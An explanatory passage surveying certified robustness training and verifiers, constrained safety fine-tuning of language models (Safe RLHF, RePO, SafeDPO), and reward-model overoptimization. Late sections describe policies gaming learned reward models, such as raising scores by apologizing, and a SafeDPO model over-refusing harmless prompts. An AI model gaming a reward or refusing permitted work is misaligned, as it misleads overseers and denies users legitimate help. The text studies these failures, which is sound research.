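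### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity.

A bound is discontinuous where it switches abruptly between formulas. In the tiny network, CROWN's lower limit for the first output is 1 when w = −0.01 and 0.01 when w = 0.01, because the lower line switches from 0 to v as w passes 0. The true minimum is 1 in both cases. Similarly, hBox's lower limit for the second output falls towards −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to the correct value of 0 at w = 1, where the hidden units' sign becomes certain.

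A gradient contains no information about the loss beyond a jump. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by treating CROWN's limit for the first output as a loss to minimize. Starting from w = 0.5, gradient descent reduces w and the loss falls towards 0. If a step takes w below 0, the loss jumps to 1 and is flat there, so gradient descent cannot move w back.

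Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient and express the output bounds in terms of δ. With IBP, the result is piecewise linear. With CROWN and DeepZ, the slope of the upper line is u/(u − l), which has δ in both the numerator and the denominator. Adding many such fractions gives a ratio of high-degree polynomials. In the worst case, the degree may be as high as 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. A loss of this kind can have many poor local minima where training gets stuck.

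Of the five bounds, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. hBox is insensitive but discontinuous, DeepZ is continuous but sensitive, and the two CROWN variants are discontinuous and sensitive. It is hard to separate the effects of three properties with only five bounds, so Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test.

The researchers deliberately loosened IBP's bounds before every rectified linear layer. One version always added the same amount, ω, to each side. The other added an amount that varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, with F jumps per unit of the bound's value. Raising F adds jumps but has little effect on the average tightness. With ω = 2, certified robustness was 78.3% at F = 1, 68.0% at F = 100 and 11.3% at F = 1,000, which is about what a network would score by labeling every digit a "1".

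The sawtooth version is always at least as tight as the constant one, which reached 73.4%. Tightness therefore helps when there are few jumps, but many jumps can cancel the benefit. The test does not completely isolate the effect of the jumps, because a larger F also steepens the slopes between them to 1 + ωF, which makes the gradient more misleading.

Balauca and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing the loss while keeping the bound fixed. They replace the loss with its average over small, normally distributed random changes to the weights. This average is continuous and differentiable everywhere, even if the original loss is not. They estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE uses only the loss values at the perturbed weights, while RGS averages the gradients there and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy with and without smoothing.

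| Bound | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed, PGPE | Smoothed, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tighter bounds do better, as expected from the theorem. This supports the view that tight bounds fail because they are hard to optimize. However, the best smoothed result is only 0.65 percentage points above ordinary IBP training. The amount of smoothing also matters. In one test, a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, but 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

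A surrogate therefore has to be optimizable as well as faithful to the specification. The steep sigmoid and the sharp log-sum-exp had the same conflict, since their gradients became less useful as they became more accurate. With certified bounds, faithfulness also depends on the network, which changes during training. IBP is very loose on an ordinary network, but training with IBP favors weights that keep the intervals narrow, so its surrogate gap can be much smaller at the end of training than at the start. A tightness score measured on an ordinary network doesn't reflect this change.

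### Unsound training, sound checking

Keeping the intervals narrow rules out many networks that would classify ordinary images well. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports an example on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. At ε = 2/255, which lets each color value move by two of its 255 steps, an IBP-trained network classified 67.5% of unchanged images correctly, while a network of the same architecture trained on images generated by an attack classified 88.7% correctly.

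The leading methods now give up soundness during training to recover some of this accuracy. SABR uses an attack to find a bad image and then applies IBP to a smaller box around it, ignoring the rest of the ball. TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of IBP's overestimate. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses,

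α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss).

None of these losses can be used to prove anything about the network. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, the attack loss on an image is 0.2, the true worst-case loss is 0.9 and the IBP loss is 3. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.48. If this were a sound bound, it would prove the network robust at this image, because it is below 0.69. But the true worst-case loss is 0.9, so some permitted change to the image makes the network choose the wrong class.

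An inaccurate training loss is acceptable because the evidence for safety comes from a separate, sound verifier that the designer runs after training. Errors in the loss can lower the share of images the verifier certifies but cannot produce a false certificate. The verifier can also be much slower than the training bound, since it runs once rather than at every update. The usual choice is α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. If the bounds do not settle a case, it splits the case in two, for example by assuming that a unit's input is positive in one half and negative in the other. It then computes tighter bounds for each half and continues until it reaches an answer or runs out of time.

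AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' own method, is the newest in their comparison. It first trains a "teacher" network on images produced by an attack. It then trains a "student" network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged ones. KL divergence measures the mismatch, and an IBP loss keeps the student easy to verify. The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, but if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the student matches them with a lead of log 18, or about 2.9.

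Each cell below gives accuracy on unchanged images, followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger pictures.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5%; 56.0% | 48.5%; 35.3% | 26.8%; 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9%; 63.6% | 52.7%; 35.3% | 30.6%; 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8%; 64.4% | 54.3%; 35.4% | 36.0%; 27.7% |
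| AD-CERT | 79.2%; 65.1% | 53.7%; 35.8% | 40.1%; 28.2% |

At the small radii, the unsound losses improve both kinds of accuracy. At 8/255, they improve ordinary accuracy but hardly change certified accuracy. (A network with a special architecture, SortNet, reached 40.4% there.)

Robustness and provable robustness can differ widely. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a strong suite of attacks failed on 72.4% of images for the teacher and 68.4% for the student, so the teacher may be more robust. But the verifier certified 65.1% of images for the student and, within 1,000 seconds each, none of the first ten it tried for the teacher. The teacher's reported figure of roughly 0% is only an estimate, because ten failures are consistent with a certifiable share of up to about 26%, but even that is well below the student's share.

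The weight α controls this trade-off. As Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, the student's ordinary accuracy and its resistance to attacks rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the IBP loss had too little influence to keep the network verifiable.

### How much of the progress is tuning?

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) questions how researchers compare these methods. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report a single setting. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They ran 300 trials per benchmark, using fast incomplete verifiers during the search and α,β-CROWN only for the settings it selected.

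Older methods did much better than their published results. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that shifts from CROWN-IBP bounds to plain IBP during training, gained almost six percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods compared, including plain IBP, contributed to the combined front, and the study concludes that progress at larger radii has stalled. At the smaller radii, SABR had the best ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy.

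They also found that researchers commonly choose settings using the test images. When they chose settings on separate images, every front was worse, so published figures overstate how well these methods work on new data.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. A tuned MTL-IBP network with the same seven-layer architecture reached 83.5% ordinary and 66.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, beating AD-CERT on both. Some of that lead may come from tuning on test images. In Melis and colleagues' own comparisons, AD-CERT beat CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, by 5.4 points of certified accuracy when they trained both with the same teacher and settings, but by only 0.5 points when they used CC-DIST's published result.

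### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The tuned MTL-IBP network comes from the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool decides it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

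The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Decided |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
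| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, and the time limit is now under two minutes. Difficulty depends on more than size. The VGG-16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image, and there is much less to check when only a few pixels change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but their operations are harder to bound. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are almost all +1 or −1, the tools found counterexamples to some properties but proved none.

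Networks from certified training are also becoming hard to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 checks on six MTL-IBP networks. The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38. Kaulen and colleagues argue that training should aim for networks that are quick to verify. In their study, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced one method's total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

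Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN once. Agate had 955 such results, many due to a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Singh and colleagues reduce one source of error with a program that automatically checks whether a verifier's mathematical rules are sound for networks of any size. The program does not check the code that implements those rules.

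For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a tool's claim that a property holds counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, far more than any other tool could prove. That may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark is poorly suited to catching a tool that reports that properties hold when they don't.

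### What a certificate leaves out

Even a correct certificate covers only the formal specification, and the norm ball only roughly captures "changes no person would notice". Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side can turn a white pixel black. Few people would notice the shift, but it changes that pixel by 1, which puts the image far outside a ball of radius 0.3. The specification is therefore too lenient, because it doesn't require the network to handle such shifts. It is also stricter than intended, because the ball contains digits covered in a clearly visible gray pattern.

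Some of the competition's benchmarks are designed to model real changes more closely. MetaRoom tests whether an image classifier keeps its answer when a camera moves or turns slightly. The permitted movement is tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The formal problem also lets each pixel vary independently over the range it covers during the movement, so it includes images that no camera position would produce. The best tools decided 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The proofs cover the real movement, provided the pixel ranges are right, but the counterexamples may not be real views.

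Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and verifies this generator together with the classifier. The proof covers the slants the generator can produce, which may not match those in real handwriting.

For text, the safeNLP benchmark tests whether a small classifier recognizes, for example, every way of asking a chatbot if it is human. Its designers generated variations of each sentence and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks the smallest box that contains those lists. Most points in the box probably don't correspond to any sentence, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside it. The certificate covers the 4,000-parameter classifier but not the language model that supplies its inputs.

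The remaining omission is rounding error. Most verifiers prove a property of an ideal network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In real arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. However, 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than double precision can store, so the result is 0 if the computer works from left to right and rounds down, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1.

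*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed one. A large margin between the classes makes such a failure less likely in ordinary use. For the margin to guarantee robustness, the designer would need to show that it exceeds the largest possible rounding error for every order of operations the deployed system might use.

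## Does a safe average across prompts mean safe answers?

No verifier can check "give no harmful answer", because nobody can write the requirement as a formula. Developers instead train a cost model on human labels and limit the scores it gives. The usual limit applies to the average score over many prompts, and a language model can meet it while a large share of its answers are harmful. This happens even if every individual score is correct, as we assume here. (Errors in the scores are a separate problem.)

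### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most later work copies or tries to improve. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is fine-tuning that uses a learned reward model.

The method starts with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Annotators mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, detailed advice ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for safety. Annotators agreed with each other more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

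The reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons. It models the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the sigmoid. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probability, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

A safety limit needs a cost of zero to mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The cost model C therefore learns from safe and unsafe labels as well as harm comparisons. The labels push σ(C) towards 1 for unsafe answers and towards 0 for safe ones, which amounts to comparing each answer with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is 0. A positive cost then means "unsafe" and a negative cost means "safe".

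Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the model might give. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, they replace it with what they call a surrogate objective, a limit on the mean:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

The designer can raise d to make the limit stricter. An adaptive Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty for harm during training. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

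After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of answers that human annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The limit on average cost accounts for only part of that drop, because each round also brought new labels and retrained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this limit as the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

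### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness of this limit "safety compensation". Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

The cost scale makes this worse. If σ(C) is roughly the probability that annotators would call an answer harmful, these two answers have probabilities of 0.005% and 99.3%, which average about 50%. But the constraint averages the costs themselves, which gives −2.5, and σ(−2.5) is only 8%. Lowering the first answer's cost to −20 would reduce its probability of harm by less than 0.005 percentage points, yet the constraint would then allow two more answers with a cost of 5.

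If every safe answer has a cost of −10 and every unsafe answer has a cost of 5, up to two thirds of the answers can be unsafe before the mean exceeds zero. The result also depends on the mix of prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to every dangerous prompt, each with a cost of 5, still passes if a third of the prompts are innocent questions whose answers each have a cost of −10.

A limit of zero on the mean cost is therefore a permissive surrogate for "no unsafe answers". In the control problems discussed earlier, the same limit was equivalent to a ban on violations because costs could not be negative. Here, negative costs can offset the violations.

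Compensation also weakens the training signal, because the multiplier falls as soon as the mean is under the limit. Peng and colleagues tested this on a set of prompts where the starting model's mean cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF made little further progress. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few for their proposed alternative.

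### Charging only for unsafe answers

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(0, C) before averaging, so safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5, and their mean is 2.5.

The rectified mean recovers the original constraint. Like the costs in control problems, max(0, C) is never negative, so its mean is zero exactly when every answer the model could give is safe. Peng and colleagues turn this into a problem without constraints:

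minimize over policies the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of { −E[R] + β·KL + λ·E[max(0, C)] }.

β weights the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. If the policy ever gives an unsafe answer, raising λ makes the expression arbitrarily large, so the policy cannot be the minimizer. If it never does, the last term is zero for every λ, leaving only the original objective.

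This proof needs λ to be unlimited, but actual training uses a capped weight. For Alpaca-7B, the main model in the experiments, λ stayed between 1 and 15. At any fixed λ, the policy that minimizes the expression has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( [R(y) − λ·max(0, C(y))] / β ),

where π₀ is the starting model. The exponential is never zero, so every unsafe answer that the starting model could give remains possible. The penalty is also weakest for borderline answers. With λ = 15, an answer with a cost of 0.1 loses only 1.5, so it would still beat a refusal with a reward 2 lower.

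The algorithm also departs from the theorem by dividing the whole update for an unsafe answer by 1 + λ. The weight on harm is then λ/(1 + λ), which is 94% at λ = 15 and never exceeds 100%. Raising λ shifts that update from helpfulness to safety, but it doesn't meet the proof's requirement that the unsafe answer's weight relative to the rest of the batch grow without limit.

Training also uses only the answers it samples. If one answer in a thousand is unsafe, 88% of batches of 128 contain no unsafe answers. RePO is best understood as a stronger penalty on the violations that appear in those samples. The equivalence theorem justifies the penalty's target but guarantees nothing about the trained model.

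### What the experiments compared

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B with RePO. They compared the RePO version of Alpaca-7B with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released, but ran Safe RLHF themselves for Llama 3.2-3B.

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
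| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had a mean cost almost 7 below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe, because its safe answers offset the unsafe ones in the average. RePO did not make answers less helpful, at least as measured by the reward model. On Alpaca-7B, RePO raised the mean reward by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

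The last two columns are based on answers to different but overlapping sets of prompts. The cost model, which had also guided training, scored answers to the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that supplied the training prompts. GPT-4 (the GPT-4o version) scored answers to 100 of those test prompts and 418 prompts from four other collections. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as safe if GPT-4 scored it above 5 out of 10.

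Most of the drop from 96% to 72% seems to come from the change of prompts. On the 100 shared-source prompts, GPT-4 judged 94% of RePO's answers safe, close to the cost model's 96%, and 81% of Safe RLHF's. On the other 418, the figures work out at 67% for RePO and 44% for Safe RLHF. The hardest collection tests common-sense physical safety, for example by asking for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. RePO gave safe answers to 49% of these prompts and Safe RLHF to 22%.

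RePO outperformed Safe RLHF on every collection, with both starting models. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the rectifier alone, but for Llama they used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF. RePO also ended with a lower mean cost, so some of its lead may come from reducing cost more strongly in general. A fairer test would tighten the limit for Safe RLHF until the mean costs matched, then compare the shares of unsafe answers.

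### A fixed penalty on the mean

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectifier, but puts it outside the average. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

E[R] − λ·max(0, E[C] − d),

with a fixed λ in place of the adaptive multiplier. Applied to the two-prompt example with d = 0, this penalty is zero, because the mean of −2.5 is already under the limit. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer. They argue that a constraint on every answer would make training chase the single worst violation, which they expect to be brittle.

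Their cost model makes compensation much less serious, though. It is a classifier that scores each answer between 0 and 1, so a very safe answer can't score far below an ordinary safe one. If two answers score about 0 and 0.99, their mean is about 0.50, which fails any reasonable limit. If the mean score is at most d, then at most a share 2d of answers can score 0.5 or more, since each of those adds at least 0.5 to the total. A limit of 0.05 would therefore keep the share of such answers to at most 10%.

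The "certifiable" part is a theorem about how large λ must be. A policy gains from exceeding the limit only if the extra reward is larger than the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε when λ ≥ R_max/ε. With rewards between 0 and 10 and ε = 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. The theorem also allows negative rewards down to −R_max, but then the extra reward can reach 2R_max, and the argument holds only if λ is at least 2R_max/ε.

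The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R_max. Human judges found their model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 of 1,172 prompts and more harmful on 455. But the two systems used different cost models as well as different penalties, so we can't tell which change helped.

### Limits on the whole distribution

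Another way to stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones is to compare the new model's costs with the starting model's rank by rank. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, order the costs of each model's answers from lowest to highest. If the new model's cost is no higher than the starting model's at every rank, a property called first-order stochastic dominance, then its worst 1% of answers, for instance, must be no worse than the starting model's worst 1%. The new model can still give harmful answers if the starting model gave them.

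As a surrogate for dominance, training requires the average improvement across all ranks to be at least κ, counting any deterioration as zero. Suppose half of the starting model's answers have a harm score of −2 and half have a score of 2, while the new model's scores are −24 and 8. The average improvement is (22 + 0)/2 = 11, which passes a requirement of κ = 10, even though the harmful half has become much worse.

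A limit on the ordinary mean would have been stricter here. The mean fell from 0 to −8, so the new model would fail a rule requiring a fall of 10. The fall in the mean equals the average improvement minus the average deterioration, so it can never exceed the average improvement. With equal weights on all ranks, every model that meets the corresponding mean limit therefore also meets the new constraint, but some models meet only the new constraint. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate does not certify dominance. They say that deterioration typically shrinks towards zero as training converges, and their guarantee of lower risk depends on this.

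The method is more useful when the designer gives more weight to the worst-ranked answers. Making an already safe answer safer then improves the average little or not at all. Weighted averages of this kind are called spectral risk measures. They include the plain mean and conditional value at risk, which puts all the weight on the worst answers.

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each set of weights. By their cost model, 55% of answers were safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave 92%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which fits the argument that equal weights are no stricter than a mean limit. Conditional value at risk gave 97%. The models trained with it had a higher mean cost than the Safe RLHF models, so ranking the two methods by mean cost would have favored Safe RLHF, even though it produced more unsafe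 answers.

The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the conditional-value-at-risk models less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9% and equal on the rest. This 3.7-point difference was smaller than the spread between training runs.

### Solving the original problem with SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the constraint on every answer and say that they can solve it without a surrogate relaxation. They give each unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then has the same form as before, but with unsafe answers removed:

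π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) if y is safe, and π(y) = 0 if it is not.

If the starting model gives an unsafe answer 80% of the time and each of two equally helpful safe answers 10% of the time, the best policy gives each safe answer half the time.

To train towards this policy, Kim and colleagues adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implied reward depends on how much fine-tuning has raised its probability relative to the starting model, and training adjusts the model until these rewards match people's preferences. SafeDPO keeps a pair if the preferred answer is safe, reverses the preference if only the other answer is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It also adds a margin to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which pushes the model to separate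 the two more widely.

Kim and colleagues prove that the changed data give the same training objective as infinite penalties would, and that the margin does not alter the best policy. They assume that the safety labels are correct and that the starting model gives a safe answer to every prompt with at least some fixed probability. The second assumption seems mild because a refusal usually counts as safe.

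These guarantees hold at the optimum, which training only approaches. The loss for a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer keeps falling as the gap between them grows, and would reach zero only if the gap were infinite. The training data also contain a limited number of answers, and a prompt whose pairs are all unsafe is left out. SafeDPO avoids replacing the constraint with an average, but it still trains on a smooth loss over a finite sample.

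Infinite penalties may not be necessary, however. Part of the proof uses a fixed penalty for every unsafe answer, even a mildly unsafe one. Suppose rewards span 10 units, β is 0.1 and the starting model answers safely at least 1% of the time. By the paper's formula, a penalty of 12 is enough to keep the best policy's probability of an unsafe answer below one in a million. RePO's penalty gives no such bound at a fixed λ, because it shrinks to zero for answers that barely exceed the safety limit.

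In a human evaluation with 200 answers per method, annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, a difference too small to show which method is safer. The methods differed more on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged all of SafeDPO's answers to the unsafe prompts harmless, and 84.5% of Safe RLHF's. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint making the model cautious about borderline cases.

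Their results include another case in which the mean is misleading. When they scored Safe RLHF and SafeDPO with the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF had the lower (safer) mean cost, at −11.8 compared with −7.7, but only 91.25% of its answers were safe, compared with 96% of SafeDPO's.

### The case for averages

A designer can estimate the average cost from a sample. If costs have a standard deviation of 8, 1,000 answers give the mean to within about 0.5, with 95% confidence. A sample can't show that every answer is safe, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁰⁶ possible answers of 512 tokens. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the need to control every possible response as the reason for relaxing the constraint.

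A limit on the mean also has strong duality: for some finite penalty weight λ*, the penalized problem has the same best value as the constrained one. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, derive this from Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that meets the limit with room to spare. A policy that refuses every risky request would normally qualify. They also derive an upper bound on λ*. If the cautious policy gets 10 units less reward than the best one and meets the limit with 5 units to spare, λ* is at most 10/5 = 2. A fixed penalty on the mean, like the one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, enforces the limit exactly at the optimum once its weight exceeds λ*.

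Wachi and colleagues use this property to split training into two steps. With safety score G (higher is safer), the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) · exp(λ*G(y)/β).

The first two factors together give the best policy for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train a model for helpfulness first, then train the result for safety with β/λ* in place of β. SACPO does this with simple algorithms such as DPO. In theory the order makes no difference, though in the experiments it sometimes did.

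Strong duality guarantees that λ* exists but does not give its value. Wachi and colleagues found it hard to adjust λ during training because evaluations of a language model are noisy. The practical version of their method, SACPO, trains one model for helpfulness and an overcautious one for safety, then averages their parameters in various proportions. SACPO still limits only the mean cost. In Peng and colleagues' tests on Alpaca-7B, its answers had a mean cost of −8.32, well under zero, but the cost model classified 19% of them as unsafe.

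The strict constraint lacks these advantages. Peng and colleagues point out that it is unlikely to satisfy Slater's condition, and in its rectified form it never can, since an average of max(0, C) can't be less than zero. Taken literally, it may also have no solution, because a language model normally gives every token, and therefore every text, some probability, including harmful texts. Such a network can approach but not reach even the exact solution behind SafeDPO, which gives harmful answers a probability of zero.

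These are good reasons to use an average, but they don't require averaging the raw cost. The share of unsafe answers is also an average, of a score that is 1 when C is positive and 0 otherwise. If training limits this share, very safe answers can't offset harmful ones, and a policy that refuses every risky request stays strictly below any positive limit. Training can estimate the share's gradient from sampled answers, as it can for any policy that picks its actions at random.

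The share of unsafe answers is harder to control when violations are rare. If 1,000 sampled answers are all safe, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A mildly rude reply also counts the same as instructions for a weapon. A designer who cares about severity would therefore need a second limit, for example on the average severity of the worst 1% of answers.

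## What happens when harm is measured by a learned model or a set of tests?

The cost models discussed so far scored their answers correctly. Real cost models make mistakes, and optimization makes those mistakes matter more, because a search for good scores finds outputs that the model has scored wrongly as well as outputs that are good. The same problem arises when a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) keeps working until its code passes a set of tests.

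### Why the chosen output's score is too good

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Suppose every answer has a true quality of 0, and each score is the true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A typical answer's score is right on average, but the chosen answer's score is the largest of n random numbers, so it tends to be too high.

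| Number of answers | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0 |

For large n, the overstatement is roughly √(2 log n), which grows slowly but has no upper limit.

This effect can let harmful answers past a limit on a harm score. Suppose every answer has a true harm score 1 unit above the limit, and the noise is the same as before. A single answer passes 16% of the time. If the developer draws ten answers and keeps the one with the lowest measured score, that answer passes 82% of the time.

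When the answers also differ in quality, selection finds some real quality along with the noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the mixture. If quality X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed around zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. Noise of this kind makes the selected answer's score higher than its quality on average, but it never makes further selection harmful.

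### Errors that favor particular outputs

The errors can lower true quality only if they depend on what the outputs contain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does no harm in best-of-n selection, because the ranking stays the same. An error that favors one kind of output can change the ranking. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy could raise its score by apologizing.

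*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which such an error makes the worst answer score highest. A language model gives one of three answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of true quality (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%). If the feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

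Fine-tuning multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, as in the formula for the best policy in RLHF. A smaller β optimizes the score more strongly.

| β | Share of the third answer | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

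True quality rises at first because the good answer displaces the mediocre one. It falls once the worst answer, which has the highest score, displaces both.

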